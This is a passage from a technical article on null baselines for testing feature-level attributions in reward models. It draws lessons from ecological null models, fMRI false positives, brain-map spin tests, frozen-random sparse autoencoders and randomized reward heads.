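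Molina and Stone (2019), in *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models*, object to calling such percentages error rates. By definition, a null rejects tables made by its own recipe at the chosen rate. A higher rate shows only that the test tables came from a different recipe, so the comparison favours whichever null is most similar to the recipes chosen for the test. Gotelli's figures are consistent with this. Three of his four recipes keep the row totals exactly. The fourth scatters occurrences over the whole table, as does the shuffle in the top left cell, so that shuffle should have rejected only about 10% of those tables. To average 76%, it must have rejected roughly 98% of the others.

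Molina and Stone conclude that researchers have to choose a null from what they know about the system, because comparing nulls on artificial data cannot settle the choice. They are right, but the percentages are still useful because they show how badly a test can go wrong when some species are common, others are rare, and the null ignores the difference. The features of a sparse autoencoder also differ in frequency, and researchers can measure by how much before choosing a null.

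### When the null already contains the effect

A null that keeps more structure can hide the effect being tested. Suppose competition has driven a bird from nine of its ten islands. Its row total is now 1, and a null that keeps row totals will place the bird on one island in every shuffle. The null already includes the largest effect of competition, the loss of nine islands, so the test cannot detect it. Robert Colwell and David Winkler named this the Narcissus effect in 1984. A null that draws on species that have already been through competition will understate its role because, in a line that Molina and Stone quote, "its effect is already reflected in the pool". Ecologists call the opposite fault, in which a null is so loose that even random data seem to differ from it, the Jack Horner effect.

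Critics of Connor and Simberloff suspected that keeping both sets of totals would hide real competition. Gotelli tested a version of this worry on an artificial table of 20 species and 20 sites, in which 100 of the 190 pairs of species never shared a site. He swapped entries at random within each row, a few at a time, and tracked the p-value. Under a null that kept both sets of totals, the C-score stayed significant until he had rearranged about half of the entries. So a test with a strict null can still detect a strong pattern in how the entries are arranged. His experiment cannot show how much such a test misses when competition has changed the totals, as in the example of the bird with one island left.

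The procedure transfers easily to reward models. A researcher can plant an effect of known size, for example by adding a small multiple of one feature's activation to the reward, and check whether the comparison detects it. If the comparison misses a planted effect as large as the one claimed, a non-significant result on the real reward has little value.

### The dead salmon and the smoothness of noise

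The dead salmon mentioned earlier was a physical null baseline. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned the fish while asking it to judge the emotions of people in photographs (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*). The experiment kept the scanner, its noise and the whole statistical analysis, but there was no brain activity to detect.

A scanner of this kind divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Bennett and colleagues compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in 8,064 voxels. They counted a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a cluster of at least three. Sixteen voxels met both criteria. One cluster in the brain cavity measured 81 cubic millimetres and had a cluster-level p-value of 0.001. Once they applied standard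 corrections for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

With 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001, about eight voxels should pass by chance. The cluster rule is supposed to remove them, since three such voxels would rarely be neighbours if each varied independently. But neighbouring voxels share noise, and the analysis also blurs the images, so false positives come in clumps. The researchers found that the most variable voxels in the salmon scan also sat together, near the areas with the strongest signal. Bennett and colleagues' later journal paper on the scan cites a simulation by others in which pure noise still produced "active" clusters almost every time, with a p-value threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels.

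A cluster rule that ignores smoothness in effect compares the scan with a null in which neighbouring voxels are unrelated. The scan of one fish is a single draw from a null distribution, so it shows that the error can occur but doesn't measure how often. The poster and the journal paper report the same result, though they differ on details such as the number of photographs (15 in one, 48 in the other).

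### Rotating a brain map

Smoothness causes the same problem when researchers compare two brain maps, such as one of gene activity and one of changes caused by a disease. Nearby regions have similar values in both maps, so two unrelated maps can match over large areas by chance.

As a rough example, suppose two maps each have 400 regions but are so smooth that the regions behave like 40 independent patches of ten. A naive shuffle reassigns all 400 values separately, which produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 1/√400 = 0.05. Any observed correlation beyond ±0.098 will therefore count as significant at the 5% level. But correlations between unrelated maps this smooth have a standard deviation of about 1/√40 = 0.16, so more than half of these unrelated pairs would pass the test.

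The spin test avoids most of this. Researchers project the folded surface of the brain onto a sphere, rotate one map by a random angle and recompute its correlation with the other map. The rotated map keeps nearly the same smoothness but no longer lines up with the other. *Transcriptional cartography integrates multiscale biology of the human cortex* repeats this 1,000 times to build a null distribution.

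In 2021 Markello and Misic compared naive and smoothness-preserving methods, and the website *Spatial null models* documents how each works. *Null map performance*, part of the documentation for the NiSpace software package, explains the design. A computer generates pairs of smooth maps independently of each other, so their true correlation is zero and every p-value below 0.05 is a false positive. Naive nulls consistently produced too many false positives. Methods that preserve smoothness produced fewer, but still more than the intended 5%, and their performance varied from one analysis to another.

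Rotation preserves smoothness only approximately, because flattening a folded surface onto a sphere distorts distances. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* examines the consequences. Koussis, Pang and colleagues work on surrogate maps, which are artificial maps with the same smoothness as the real one. Since a null built on the right principle can still be inaccurate, it needs testing on data with no effect. For a reward model, that could mean running the whole analysis on many random heads and checking that about 5% of them come out significant at the 5% level.

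A null for testing a group of genes against a brain map can replace the map and leave the genes alone. Genes are often active together, and this keeps the correlations between them. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes* nevertheless found that, with some test statistics, several random maps were significantly related to every simulated group of genes. Those maps tended to be correlated with genes in general, so any group of genes would probably look relevant.

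A reward model that favours length could produce the same result. Length correlates with thousands of features, so an arbitrary group of them would seem related to the reward. A researcher who wants to claim that one group is special needs a second null that keeps the reward unchanged and draws other groups of features. *Cortical structural differences in major depressive disorder correlate with cell type-specific transcriptional signatures* uses both kinds of null, rotating the brain regions in one and randomly relabelling the genes in the other.

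### Surrogates that keep simple statistics

Recordings of many neurons over time have more kinds of structure to keep than a brain map, which has one value per location, and they resemble a model's hidden states more closely. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, worried that striking patterns in such recordings might follow from simpler facts, for example that some neurons fire together, that activity changes gradually and that similar tasks evoke similar responses. They developed methods for generating artificial recordings that match the real ones in their averages and in their covariances across neurons, times and experimental conditions, but are otherwise random. A pattern that is just as strong in the artificial recordings needs no further explanation. They applied the test to published findings from the prefrontal and motor cortices.

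For the hidden states at the final token, the simplest version takes a few lines. Let μ be the average hidden state and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. Find a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, draw a vector z of independent standard normal numbers, and compute

h* = μ + Lz

The surrogate states h* have the same mean and covariance as the real ones, but no sparse features and no connection to any text. Because the reward head is linear, the surrogate rewards w_r · h* + b also have the same mean and variance as the real rewards. An SAE trained on h* will still return a dictionary in which some feature ranks first. If that feature accounts for as much of the variance in reward as the real dictionary's top feature, the covariance of the hidden states is enough to explain the size of the result.

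### What to keep in a reward model

The table applies these lessons to feature-level attribution. Its entries rest on analogy and arithmetic, not on measured error rates for reward models.

| Property to keep | Counterpart in ecology or neuroscience | False finding if the null does not keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation frequency: how often the feature fires | Row totals | A common feature seems to affect the reward margin because it has more chances to differ between responses |
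| Activation size: how strongly it fires | Number of individuals of a species at a site | A feature with large activations seems important because its chance differences are also large |
| Feature correlations: which features fire together | Genes that are active together | Several near-copies of one feature look like independent pieces of evidence |
| Response length | Differences between islands | A feature that fires more in longer text seems to be something people prefer |
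| Hidden-state covariance | Smoothness of brain maps, covariances of neural recordings | Any direction along which hidden states vary a lot seems special next to random directions |

Ignoring frequency can mislead us as badly here as it did with the finches. Suppose one feature fires on half of all responses and the features in the null fire on 1%. They all have an activation of 1 when they fire and the same coefficient w_r · d_i, and none is related to which response people chose. Over 1,000 preference pairs, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses has a standard deviation of about 0.022 for the common feature and 0.0045 for the rare ones. At a 5% threshold taken from the rare features, the common feature will look significant about 70% of the time. Activation size matters too, because a feature that fires five times as strongly at the same frequency has chance differences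 five times as large.

Shuffling each feature separately makes coincidences among correlated features look far less likely than they are. If five features are copies of one another and have nothing to do with the reward, the chance that all five land in the top 5% of the list is 1 in 20. Under this null, it is about 3 in 10 million.

Hidden states also vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a hidden state has 4,000 coordinates and ten directions carry half of its variance equally. Each of the ten has 200 times the variance of an average direction, so projections onto it have a standard deviation about 14 times as large. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the hidden state, so it will probably place features along these directions. Those features would score higher than uniformly random directions on many measures even if they had no meaning.

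Length is the hardest property to handle because it may be what the model rewards. Suppose the longer response is chosen in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and a politeness feature is always more active on the longer response. The feature is then more active on the chosen response in 600 pairs. Randomly relabelling the responses within each pair gives 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the feature looks highly significant. A null that labels the longer response as chosen with probability 0.6 gives 600 on average, so the feature no longer looks significant.

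But if the claim is that people prefer longer responses, the second null already contains the effect, and the researcher has recreated the Narcissus problem. A feature for thorough explanations is a harder case. Thorough explanations take more words, so the feature might fail against the null that keeps length even though people do value thoroughness. Gotelli recommends running several nulls in such cases, because seeing which null makes a result disappear shows which assumption the result depends on. He concedes that this also tempts researchers to look for the null that supports their preconceptions, so they should name the null that will decide the claim before running any.

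## Random dictionaries

Two dictionaries can divide the same reward quite differently, as the toy example showed. Comparing the learned dictionary with a random one tests whether the learned one deserves more trust. If random features get equally good attribution scores, the learned dictionary's ranking mostly reflects the number of features available.

Drawing random directions takes seconds, while an SAE with random parts takes about as long to train as a real one. Random directions are enough for claims about alignment, but claims about contributions and labels also depend on when each feature fires, which a direction alone does not determine.

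### The chance level for alignment

To make a random direction, a researcher draws one standard normal number for each coordinate and divides the resulting vector by its length. Every direction is then equally likely, which statisticians call isotropy.

Its typical cosine with w_r takes only a few lines to derive. Turn the coordinate axes until w_r lies along the first one. The cosine is now simply the first coordinate of the random direction. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and all of them have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine is positive as often as it is negative, so its standard deviation is

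1/√d

The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of coordinates. Both reward models that Nadaf studied use vectors with 4,096 coordinates, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The distribution is very close to normal, so the largest of 65,536 such cosines is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above zero, or 0.07.

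Ordinary intuitions about cosines fail at this scale. Nadaf's library classes two reward directions as orthogonal when their absolute cosine is below 0.2, but 0.2 is nearly 13 standard deviations from the value expected by chance. If the best of 65,536 features has a cosine of 0.05, the best of 65,536 random directions would usually have a higher one.

### Directions that follow the hidden states

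Isotropic directions are easy to beat because SAE features tend to lie where hidden states vary most. A fairer null draws directions from the covariance of the hidden states. The researcher computes Lz, with the same matrix L as for the surrogate hidden states described earlier, and scales the result to length 1. The standard deviation of its cosine with w_r is roughly

√(k/d)

where k is the variance of the hidden states along w_r divided by their average variance over all directions. If k is 1, this is 1/64 again. If hidden states vary ten times more than average along w_r, it is √10/64, or about 0.05.

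Anyone with stored hidden states can calculate k, because the variance of the hidden states along w_r is the variance of the rewards divided by the squared length of w_r. Training on preferences pulls chosen and rejected responses apart along w_r, so a k well above 1 would not be surprising. The approximation gets worse when a few directions carry most of the variance, and simulating the draws is then safer.

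The table gives the resulting thresholds for a one-sided test in 4,096 dimensions.

| Cosine with w_r | Isotropic directions | Covariance-matched directions, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.016 | 0.049 |
| 5% threshold for a feature named in advance | 0.026 | 0.081 |
| Typical largest of 65,536 | 0.067 | 0.21 |
| 5% threshold for the largest of 65,536 | 0.075 | 0.24 |

If a dictionary's best feature has a cosine of 0.1, a random dictionary of 65,536 isotropic directions would have about a five-in-a-million chance of containing a direction that reaches that value. If the random directions were covariance-matched instead, about 1,400 of them would exceed it in every draw.

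A researcher can draw random directions without estimating the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which takes many thousands of responses in 4,096 dimensions. Each direction is the difference between the hidden states of two unrelated responses, scaled to length 1. Before scaling, the dot product of this difference with the reward head's weight vector, w_r, equals the difference between the two rewards. Comparing a feature with these directions therefore tests whether it aligns with w_r more closely than an ordinary difference between two responses does.

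Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed how much the choice of random directions matters in a small language model. They pushed the hidden states of layer 6 along various directions and measured how far the predicted next-token probabilities moved. In every SAE tested, feature directions had a larger effect than isotropic random directions. Compared with covariance-matched random directions, the features of some SAEs had a larger effect and those of others a smaller one, depending on the SAE's type and sparsity. Differences between two real hidden states had almost the same effect as differences between two Gaussian vectors with the right covariance, which supports using the Gaussian vectors as a substitute for real hidden states.

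Earlier work by Heimersheim and a co-author pushed each hidden state towards a random one, an error that later work corrected. The direction of that push is the random state minus the state being edited, so the edit partly subtracts the state from itself, which has a large effect of its own. Both states in the difference should instead come from other responses.

The covariance-matched null can also be too strict because of the Narcissus effect. If politeness accounts for much of the variance along w_r, every covariance-matched direction contains a little politeness, so the politeness feature has to outscore directions that already contain some of it. This null is still the better one for testing a claim about alignment, because a feature can score well against isotropic directions just by having high variance.

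Restricting the draws further, to a few dominant directions, is risky because it can make the null easier to beat than an isotropic one. *SteerCheck* (2026), a paper on auditing steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its hidden states), includes a null that draws only from the eight-dimensional subspace where activations vary most. If a share s of the squared length of w_r lies in that subspace, their cosines with w_r have a standard deviation of √(s/8). A share of 5% gives 0.079, five times the isotropic value, but a share of 0.1% gives 0.011, which is below it. Computing s takes one line of code and should be done before using this null.

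### Other features from the same dictionary

Isotropic directions face a different objection when the claim is about removal or steering. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) studies SAE edits meant to stop language models from revealing personal information. It points out that an isotropic direction is almost perpendicular to the region where real hidden states lie, so adding one might disrupt the model more than a feature would, for reasons unrelated to personal information. That would make isotropic directions too hard to beat. Lee and Heimersheim measured the reverse in GPT-2, where isotropic directions had the weaker effect. An auditor therefore can't assume that an isotropic baseline is too hard to beat, or that it is too easy.

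The proposed remedy is to draw 20 other live features (ones that sometimes fire) from the same SAE. Each substitute acts at the same tokens and with the same strength as the original feature, so only its direction differs. Several of the steering and removal experiments on reward models described earlier lacked this kind of control.

Beating its neighbours only shows that a feature is special within the dictionary, and the whole dictionary might still be arbitrary. Twenty substitutes are also barely enough for a test at the 5% level, because an unremarkable feature would beat all 20 about one time in 21, or 4.8%.

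### Giving random features something to fire on

A null for contributions needs activations as well as directions. The simplest one keeps the real activations and replaces only the directions. For a feature named in advance, this provides no information beyond the alignment test, because the contribution changes in exact proportion to the cosine. The SAE's features also no longer add up to the hidden state, so their contributions no longer add up to the reward.

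A random dictionary multiplies the hidden state by a random matrix R, sets negative results to zero and keeps the largest few as activations. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared a random dictionary with an SAE in a system that predicts clinical trial results, keeping 24 active features per token in both. Despite the equal sparsity, random directions still had 36–66% accuracy when scored on passages written to fit a different feature's name, compared with 2–4% for SAE features. Individual neurons scored in the same range as random directions because both are active on almost any text.

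A probable cause is that hidden states share a large common component, so the rows of R that happen to point along it rank among the top 24 on nearly every token. Subtracting the average hidden state first would help. Two dictionaries with the same number of active features per token can still have very different firing frequencies per feature, the same kind of mismatch that made the looser finch nulls misleading.

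### SAEs with frozen random parts

The most demanding version trains an SAE as usual but prevents some part of it from learning. Korznikov and colleagues tested three such baselines on ordinary language models, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. They trained every SAE on 500 million tokens of web text and tested several SAE designs, which differ in how they limit the number of active features.

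- **Frozen decoder.** The directions d_i stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when each feature should fire and how strongly.
- **Frozen encoder.** A fixed random projection of the hidden state determines each feature's activation. The SAE can learn only the thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine with its random start has to stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely.

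The frozen decoder's directions started from the covariance of the hidden states, and those of the other two baselines started isotropically. Each baseline used whichever of these two options worked better for it.

The evaluation used four scores. Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the hidden state, from 0 (no better than always guessing the average) to 1. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new texts. Causal editing replaces the feature values of one word with those of another, for example "Paris" with "Tokyo". The edit should change the intended fact (the country) and leave other facts (the language) alone, and the score averages success at both. Automated interpretability tests a feature's label by having a language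 model use it to predict which of 100 texts activate the feature.

The results below are for one SAE design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 160 active features. They are averages over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
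| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

In a single interpretability evaluation of 200 features per SAE, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline reaches both of the scores given in their abstract. The probing score (0.69, against 0.72 for trained SAEs) comes from the frozen decoder, while the editing score (0.73, against 0.72) comes from the soft-frozen one.

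The scores also look closer than they are because they don't start from zero. Guessing scores 0.5 in sparse probing. In causal editing, an edit that changes nothing leaves all the other facts intact and probably scores about 0.5. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance, and its probe did no better than guessing, but it still scored 0.485 for editing. On Llama and on layer 19 of Gemma, every strictly frozen SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.50 for editing, while the fully trained ones scored only 0.51 to 0.53. Hardly any of the SAEs could edit anything, so these near-ties mean little.

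On layer 12, where the trained SAE could edit, the frozen decoder gets 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing (0.5) in probing, which uses only activations. In editing, which also uses directions, it gets about a quarter of that SAE's advantage. The frozen encoder gets a little over 60% in both tasks. Random directions therefore reduce the SAE's performance most in editing, which suggests that the learned directions carry information.

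The significance tests show the same pattern. Across all models and baselines, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison had only three runs per side, so the 19 non-significant results are weak evidence that the SAEs are equal. The study does establish that largely random features can get a respectable benchmark score. A baseline reached an interpretability score of 0.88, so that score alone does not prove that an SAE has found real features.

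### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder produces the most striking results, but it is the least random of the baselines. If a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its initial direction, 0.8² = 64% of its squared length still lies along that initial direction. Training can put the other 36% into a single new direction, giving the feature a cosine of about 0.6 with that new direction.

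Korznikov and colleagues argue that this can't have much effect. Gemma-2-2B's hidden states have 2,304 coordinates, and the probability that a given concept's direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They are right that almost no feature could reproduce such a direction exactly, but a cosine of 0.6 is still far above the chance level of 1/48, or about 0.02.

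Tightening the limit to a minimum cosine of 0.95 reduced explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. These losses are modest, but even under this limit a feature can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a new direction, about 15 standard deviations above chance.

This rules out the soft-frozen decoder as a null for alignment in reward attribution. Its features could all have a cosine near 0.6 with w_r, while the maximum expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.07. If a real dictionary failed to beat it, the reason might be that the null had learned the same thing. The decoder is still useful for testing benchmarks, which is why Korznikov and colleagues built it. They noticed that after 5% of training, one SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its directions had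 barely moved.

### When the true features are known

A weak benchmark score can result from a flaw in the SAE or in the benchmark. To distinguish the two, Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial hidden states built from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, made about 20 active at a time, and set each SAE's number of features and sparsity to the true values.

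When all the true features fired equally often, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for every input, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features fired thousands of times more often than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

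Packing 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions is severe compression, and TopK's advantage disappeared on real hidden states, so the percentages don't transfer to a reward model. The bias towards common features is more worrying. A reward model might give a large bonus to a stock phrase that appears in one response in 50,000. An SAE could easily have no feature for that phrase. It would then spread the bonus over whichever features were active, and no null baseline on the dictionary would reveal that a feature was missing.

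### Later evidence

No one appears to have independently replicated the frozen baselines in full on language models yet. Several studies are relevant to the result, and most of them attribute it to flaws in the benchmarks.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For single-feature probing, a difference between two single-run scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035, which is larger than the 0.029 gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. Averaging over three runs lowers that threshold, but differences between training runs raise it again. Chanin also tested probing on artificial data. With 16 features per probe, almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting a feature within its range, while the average cosine similarity between true directions and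 their closest matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Because nearly every SAE passes this test, it can't separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones, so a frozen SAE's good probing score is weaker evidence against trained SAEs than it first appears.

Probing is also a doubtful measure of an SAE's worth because the information it tests for is already available in the hidden states. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) added SAE-based probes to a set of ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets and used validation data to choose the best method for each. With plenty of balanced training data, adding the SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Similarly, in *SparseRM*, random projections predicted preferences nearly as well as selected features.

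SAEs trained on different amounts of data can score similarly on benchmarks even when most of their features differ. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on as few as 5 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction, probing and several other scores were already close. But in one Gemma-2-2B SAE, only 2% of features strictly matched a feature of the 500-million-token SAE. That share rose to 29% at 50 million tokens.

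Reproducibility may therefore be a better test. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) applied it to DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that process images. Li trained SAEs from different random seeds and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another SAE. Li then removed the feature and its counterpart in separate runs and compared how the network's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the original change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. When the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. With an SAE trained on Gaussian noise with the covariance of the real hidden states, at most one pair in 2,560 passed.

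The pass rate of zero for frozen decoders was nearly inevitable. To pass at the edited layer, two directions need a cosine of at least 0.87, and with 768 coordinates the closest of 6,144 random directions typically reaches only about 0.14. The pass rate for trained SAEs is more informative because it shows that independent training runs converge on some of the same features, but that 30% to 88% of features have no counterpart that does the same thing.

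This test would be easy to run on a reward model. At the final hidden state, a feature's contribution equals the effect of removing it, so a researcher can train two SAEs there, match their features and compare contributions on each response without rerunning the model. If the top feature in one SAE has no match in the other, an auditor should not report it as something the model rewards.

### The random encoder in SARM

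The closest thing to a frozen SAE in a reward model is an ablation by Zhang and colleagues, whose model SARM computes the reward directly from SAE features. When they replaced the pretrained SAE encoder with a randomly initialised linear layer of the same size, the score on RewardBench 2 fell from 73.6 to 68.4. An SAE pretrained on all tokens, instead of only the last token of each sentence, scored 71.5.

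They take the drop as evidence for the advantage of interpretable features, but the ablation does not isolate interpretability. They don't say whether the random layer stayed frozen. Normally, the SAE encoder is frozen while the language-model layers below it and the head above it are trained. If the random layer was also frozen, the layers below could still adapt to it. If it was trained, the ablation compares two starting points, since the dictionary did not stay random.

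The drop is also uneven across the benchmark's six parts. Nearly half of it comes from the part with questions that have several equally good answers, and on mathematics the random version scored slightly higher (64.5 against 63.9). At 68.4 overall, the random version would still outrank two larger reward models, ArmoRM (66.5) and one of the GRM models (67.7). Evidently a reward model can judge responses fairly well without a pretrained dictionary.

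Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, which is a sum over all features. If two features always fire together with equal strength, head weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 produce identical rewards for every response, and therefore identical accuracy, but they divide the credit between the features differently. An experiment on attribution would have kept the random encoder frozen, trained a head on it, and compared the largest contributions and their labels with SARM's. The random version would also have had a most positive feature, and GPT-4o would probably have written a description of it.

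### Running the test on a reward model

None of these studies froze part of an SAE on a reward model and compared the attributions. The comparison requires training the real SAE and the partly frozen ones on the same hidden states with the same settings, then computing the chosen statistic, such as the largest average share of the margin, for each.

The two strict baselines test different factors of the contribution. A frozen decoder keeps w_r · d_i at its chance level but lets the SAE learn when features fire, so it suits a claim that the learned directions matter. A frozen encoder keeps the activation patterns at chance but lets the SAE learn the directions, so it suits a claim that the learned activation patterns matter. If a feature beats only one baseline, the researcher has reason to distrust the factor that the other baseline tests.

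Differences in reconstruction complicate the comparison. A dictionary that explains 85% of the variance has more reward to distribute among its features than one that explains 57%, so its top feature may get a larger share for that reason alone. Allowing the frozen SAE more active features narrows the gap, but then the dictionaries no longer match in sparsity. In Li's experiments, random decoders had two to five times as many active features as trained ones and still reconstructed less. It makes sense to run one comparison with equal sparsity and another with reconstruction as close as possible, and to distrust a result that holds only when sparsity is equal.

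The number of frozen SAEs also limits the p-value. With three frozen SAEs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4, even if the real dictionary beats them all. Reaching 1/20 requires 19. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 to train each SAE, so training 19 would take nine or ten days on the same machine. Using a tenth of the data would cut that to about a day, but the real SAE would have to be trained on the same reduced data for a fair comparison, which would make its features less reproducible. It makes sense to start with the covariance-matched directions, which take almost no compute, and to train frozen SAEs only for attributions that exceed that baseline.

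## Randomized reward heads

This baseline randomizes the reward head and keeps the features fixed, unlike a random dictionary, which changes the features instead. It tests whether the top features rank highly because of what this model rewards or would rank highly under almost any head.

Changing only a language model's head, its output layer, can reverse which of two words the model scores higher. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden state that Pythia-1B, a small language model, computes early in training for the words "The keys to the cabinet". The output layer from that stage of training scores "is" above "are", but the output layer from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, scores "are" above "is". A feature's share of the margin between the two words can therefore change a lot while its activation stays the same.

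Those were both trained output layers. A null baseline requires a head that has learned nothing about preferences, and neither Nadaf nor Zhang and colleagues compared their attributions with those from such a head.

### Three ways to randomize the head

All three versions keep the hidden states, the dictionary and the activations.

| Null head | What else it keeps | What it destroys | Claim it suits |
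|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | The length of w_r | Everything the head learned | The head points unusually closely along this feature |
| Trained weights permuted across features | The exact set of weights | Which feature has which weight | The head gives higher weights to features with desirable labels |
| Head retrained on shuffled preferences | The response pairs and the training procedure | The link between responses and human choices | The feature's weight comes from human preferences |

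**Random vector.** The researcher draws this head the same way as a random direction, then scales it to the length of w_r. Its rewards can still vary more or less than the real ones. If the variance of the hidden states is ten times larger along w_r than along an average direction, random heads produce rewards with about a third of the real standard deviation. For a statistic in units of reward, such as the largest contribution to the margin, the comparison is fairer if each random head is rescaled so that its rewards have the same standard deviation as the real ones.

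Random readouts are already a common control for probes, which are linear classifiers trained on hidden states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares a probe that detects whether a prompt is a test against random directions, using ten seeds in each of six models. The random directions have an average AUROC, the probability that a test prompt scores higher than an ordinary one, of about 0.5. That average would be expected to be about 0.5 on any data, because a random direction is as likely as its reverse, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The spread of the AUROCs is more informative, and it was narrow.

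*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them and draws random readouts from separate bands of that ranking. Drawing random reward heads the same way would show whether a feature's score depends on how much hidden states vary along the head.

Permuting the weights works only where the head reads SAE features directly, as in SARM, the model Zhang and colleagues built. An ordinary head has perhaps 4,096 weights, which determine the coefficients w_r · d_i of all 65,536 features, so a shuffled list of those coefficients would almost never correspond to a possible head.

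Permuting SARM's weights can test whether they agree with a rater's judgments of the features, but not whether the largest weight is unusually large, because every permutation has the same largest weight. The rater, who cannot see the weights, marks each labelled feature as desirable or undesirable, and the test statistic is the difference in average weight between the two groups. The permutation should swap weights only among features that fire about equally often. Training adjusts a feature's weight only when the feature is active, so the weights of rare features probably stay close to their starting values, and an unrestricted shuffle would assign those barely trained weights to common features.

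For a **shuffled-preference baseline**, the researcher freezes the backbone (everything below the head), picks the "chosen" response in each pair at random, and trains a new head. *ABC-Align* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine preferences, trains only the head of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and reaches 66% accuracy on new pairs with about 4,000 human-labelled pairs. If the hidden states are stored, training the head is a logistic regression on the differences between them, so hundreds of shuffles are practical.

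Such a head is not an isotropic random vector. For one pair, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is

(P − y)(h₁ − h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden states, P is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. A head that starts at zero gives P = 0.5 for every pair. Its first step therefore adds up hidden-state differences with random signs, and the result points mostly along directions in which responses differ a lot.

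By convergence, the pattern has reversed, and the largest random weights lie along directions in which responses hardly differ, because the data constrain those weights least. If the variance along one direction is 100 times larger than along another, the head's weight on the first is typically ten times larger after one step and ten times smaller at convergence. The shuffled heads therefore need the same number of training steps and the same regularisation as the head they are compared with. That comparison head should be retrained on the correct labels over the same frozen backbone, because the original w_r was trained jointly with the backbone.

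A model trained on noise can also acquire a recognisable bias. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained whole reward models after swapping the labels of up to half the pairs. With half swapped, accuracy fell to chance, yet the rewards had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length. Random labels cannot favour long responses on average, because any labelling that does is as likely as its reverse, which favours short ones. The positive sign is probably luck, but the size suggests a reward model can easily end up scoring by length. A length feature would then have a wide null distribution, so it would need a large weight to stand out.

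*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that a probe retrained on shuffled labels was 49% accurate. That result rules out one kind of error in the evaluation, but it doesn't show which features the probe weighted most heavily. This is a reason to examine the weights of shuffled heads as well as their accuracy.

Wu also trained models with fewer swapped labels. The average margin halved with 16% of labels swapped in one architecture and 33% in another. The same approach would work for reward heads. If a feature's contribution reflects human preferences, it should shrink steadily as the share of swapped labels rises.

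A randomized control needs more than one shuffle. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) retrains language models ten times per setting with preference weights randomly reassigned among responses to the same prompt. The real preferences produced a larger gain in margin than every reassignment, but ten controls cannot give a p-value below 1/11. Retraining only the reward head makes a thousand controls practical. But the backbone still reflects preference training, so testing whether this training created a feature also requires a comparison with the base model.

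### Why large activations top the list

Activation size can determine a ranking before the head influences it. For example, three features may have directions that are equal in length and nearly perpendicular.

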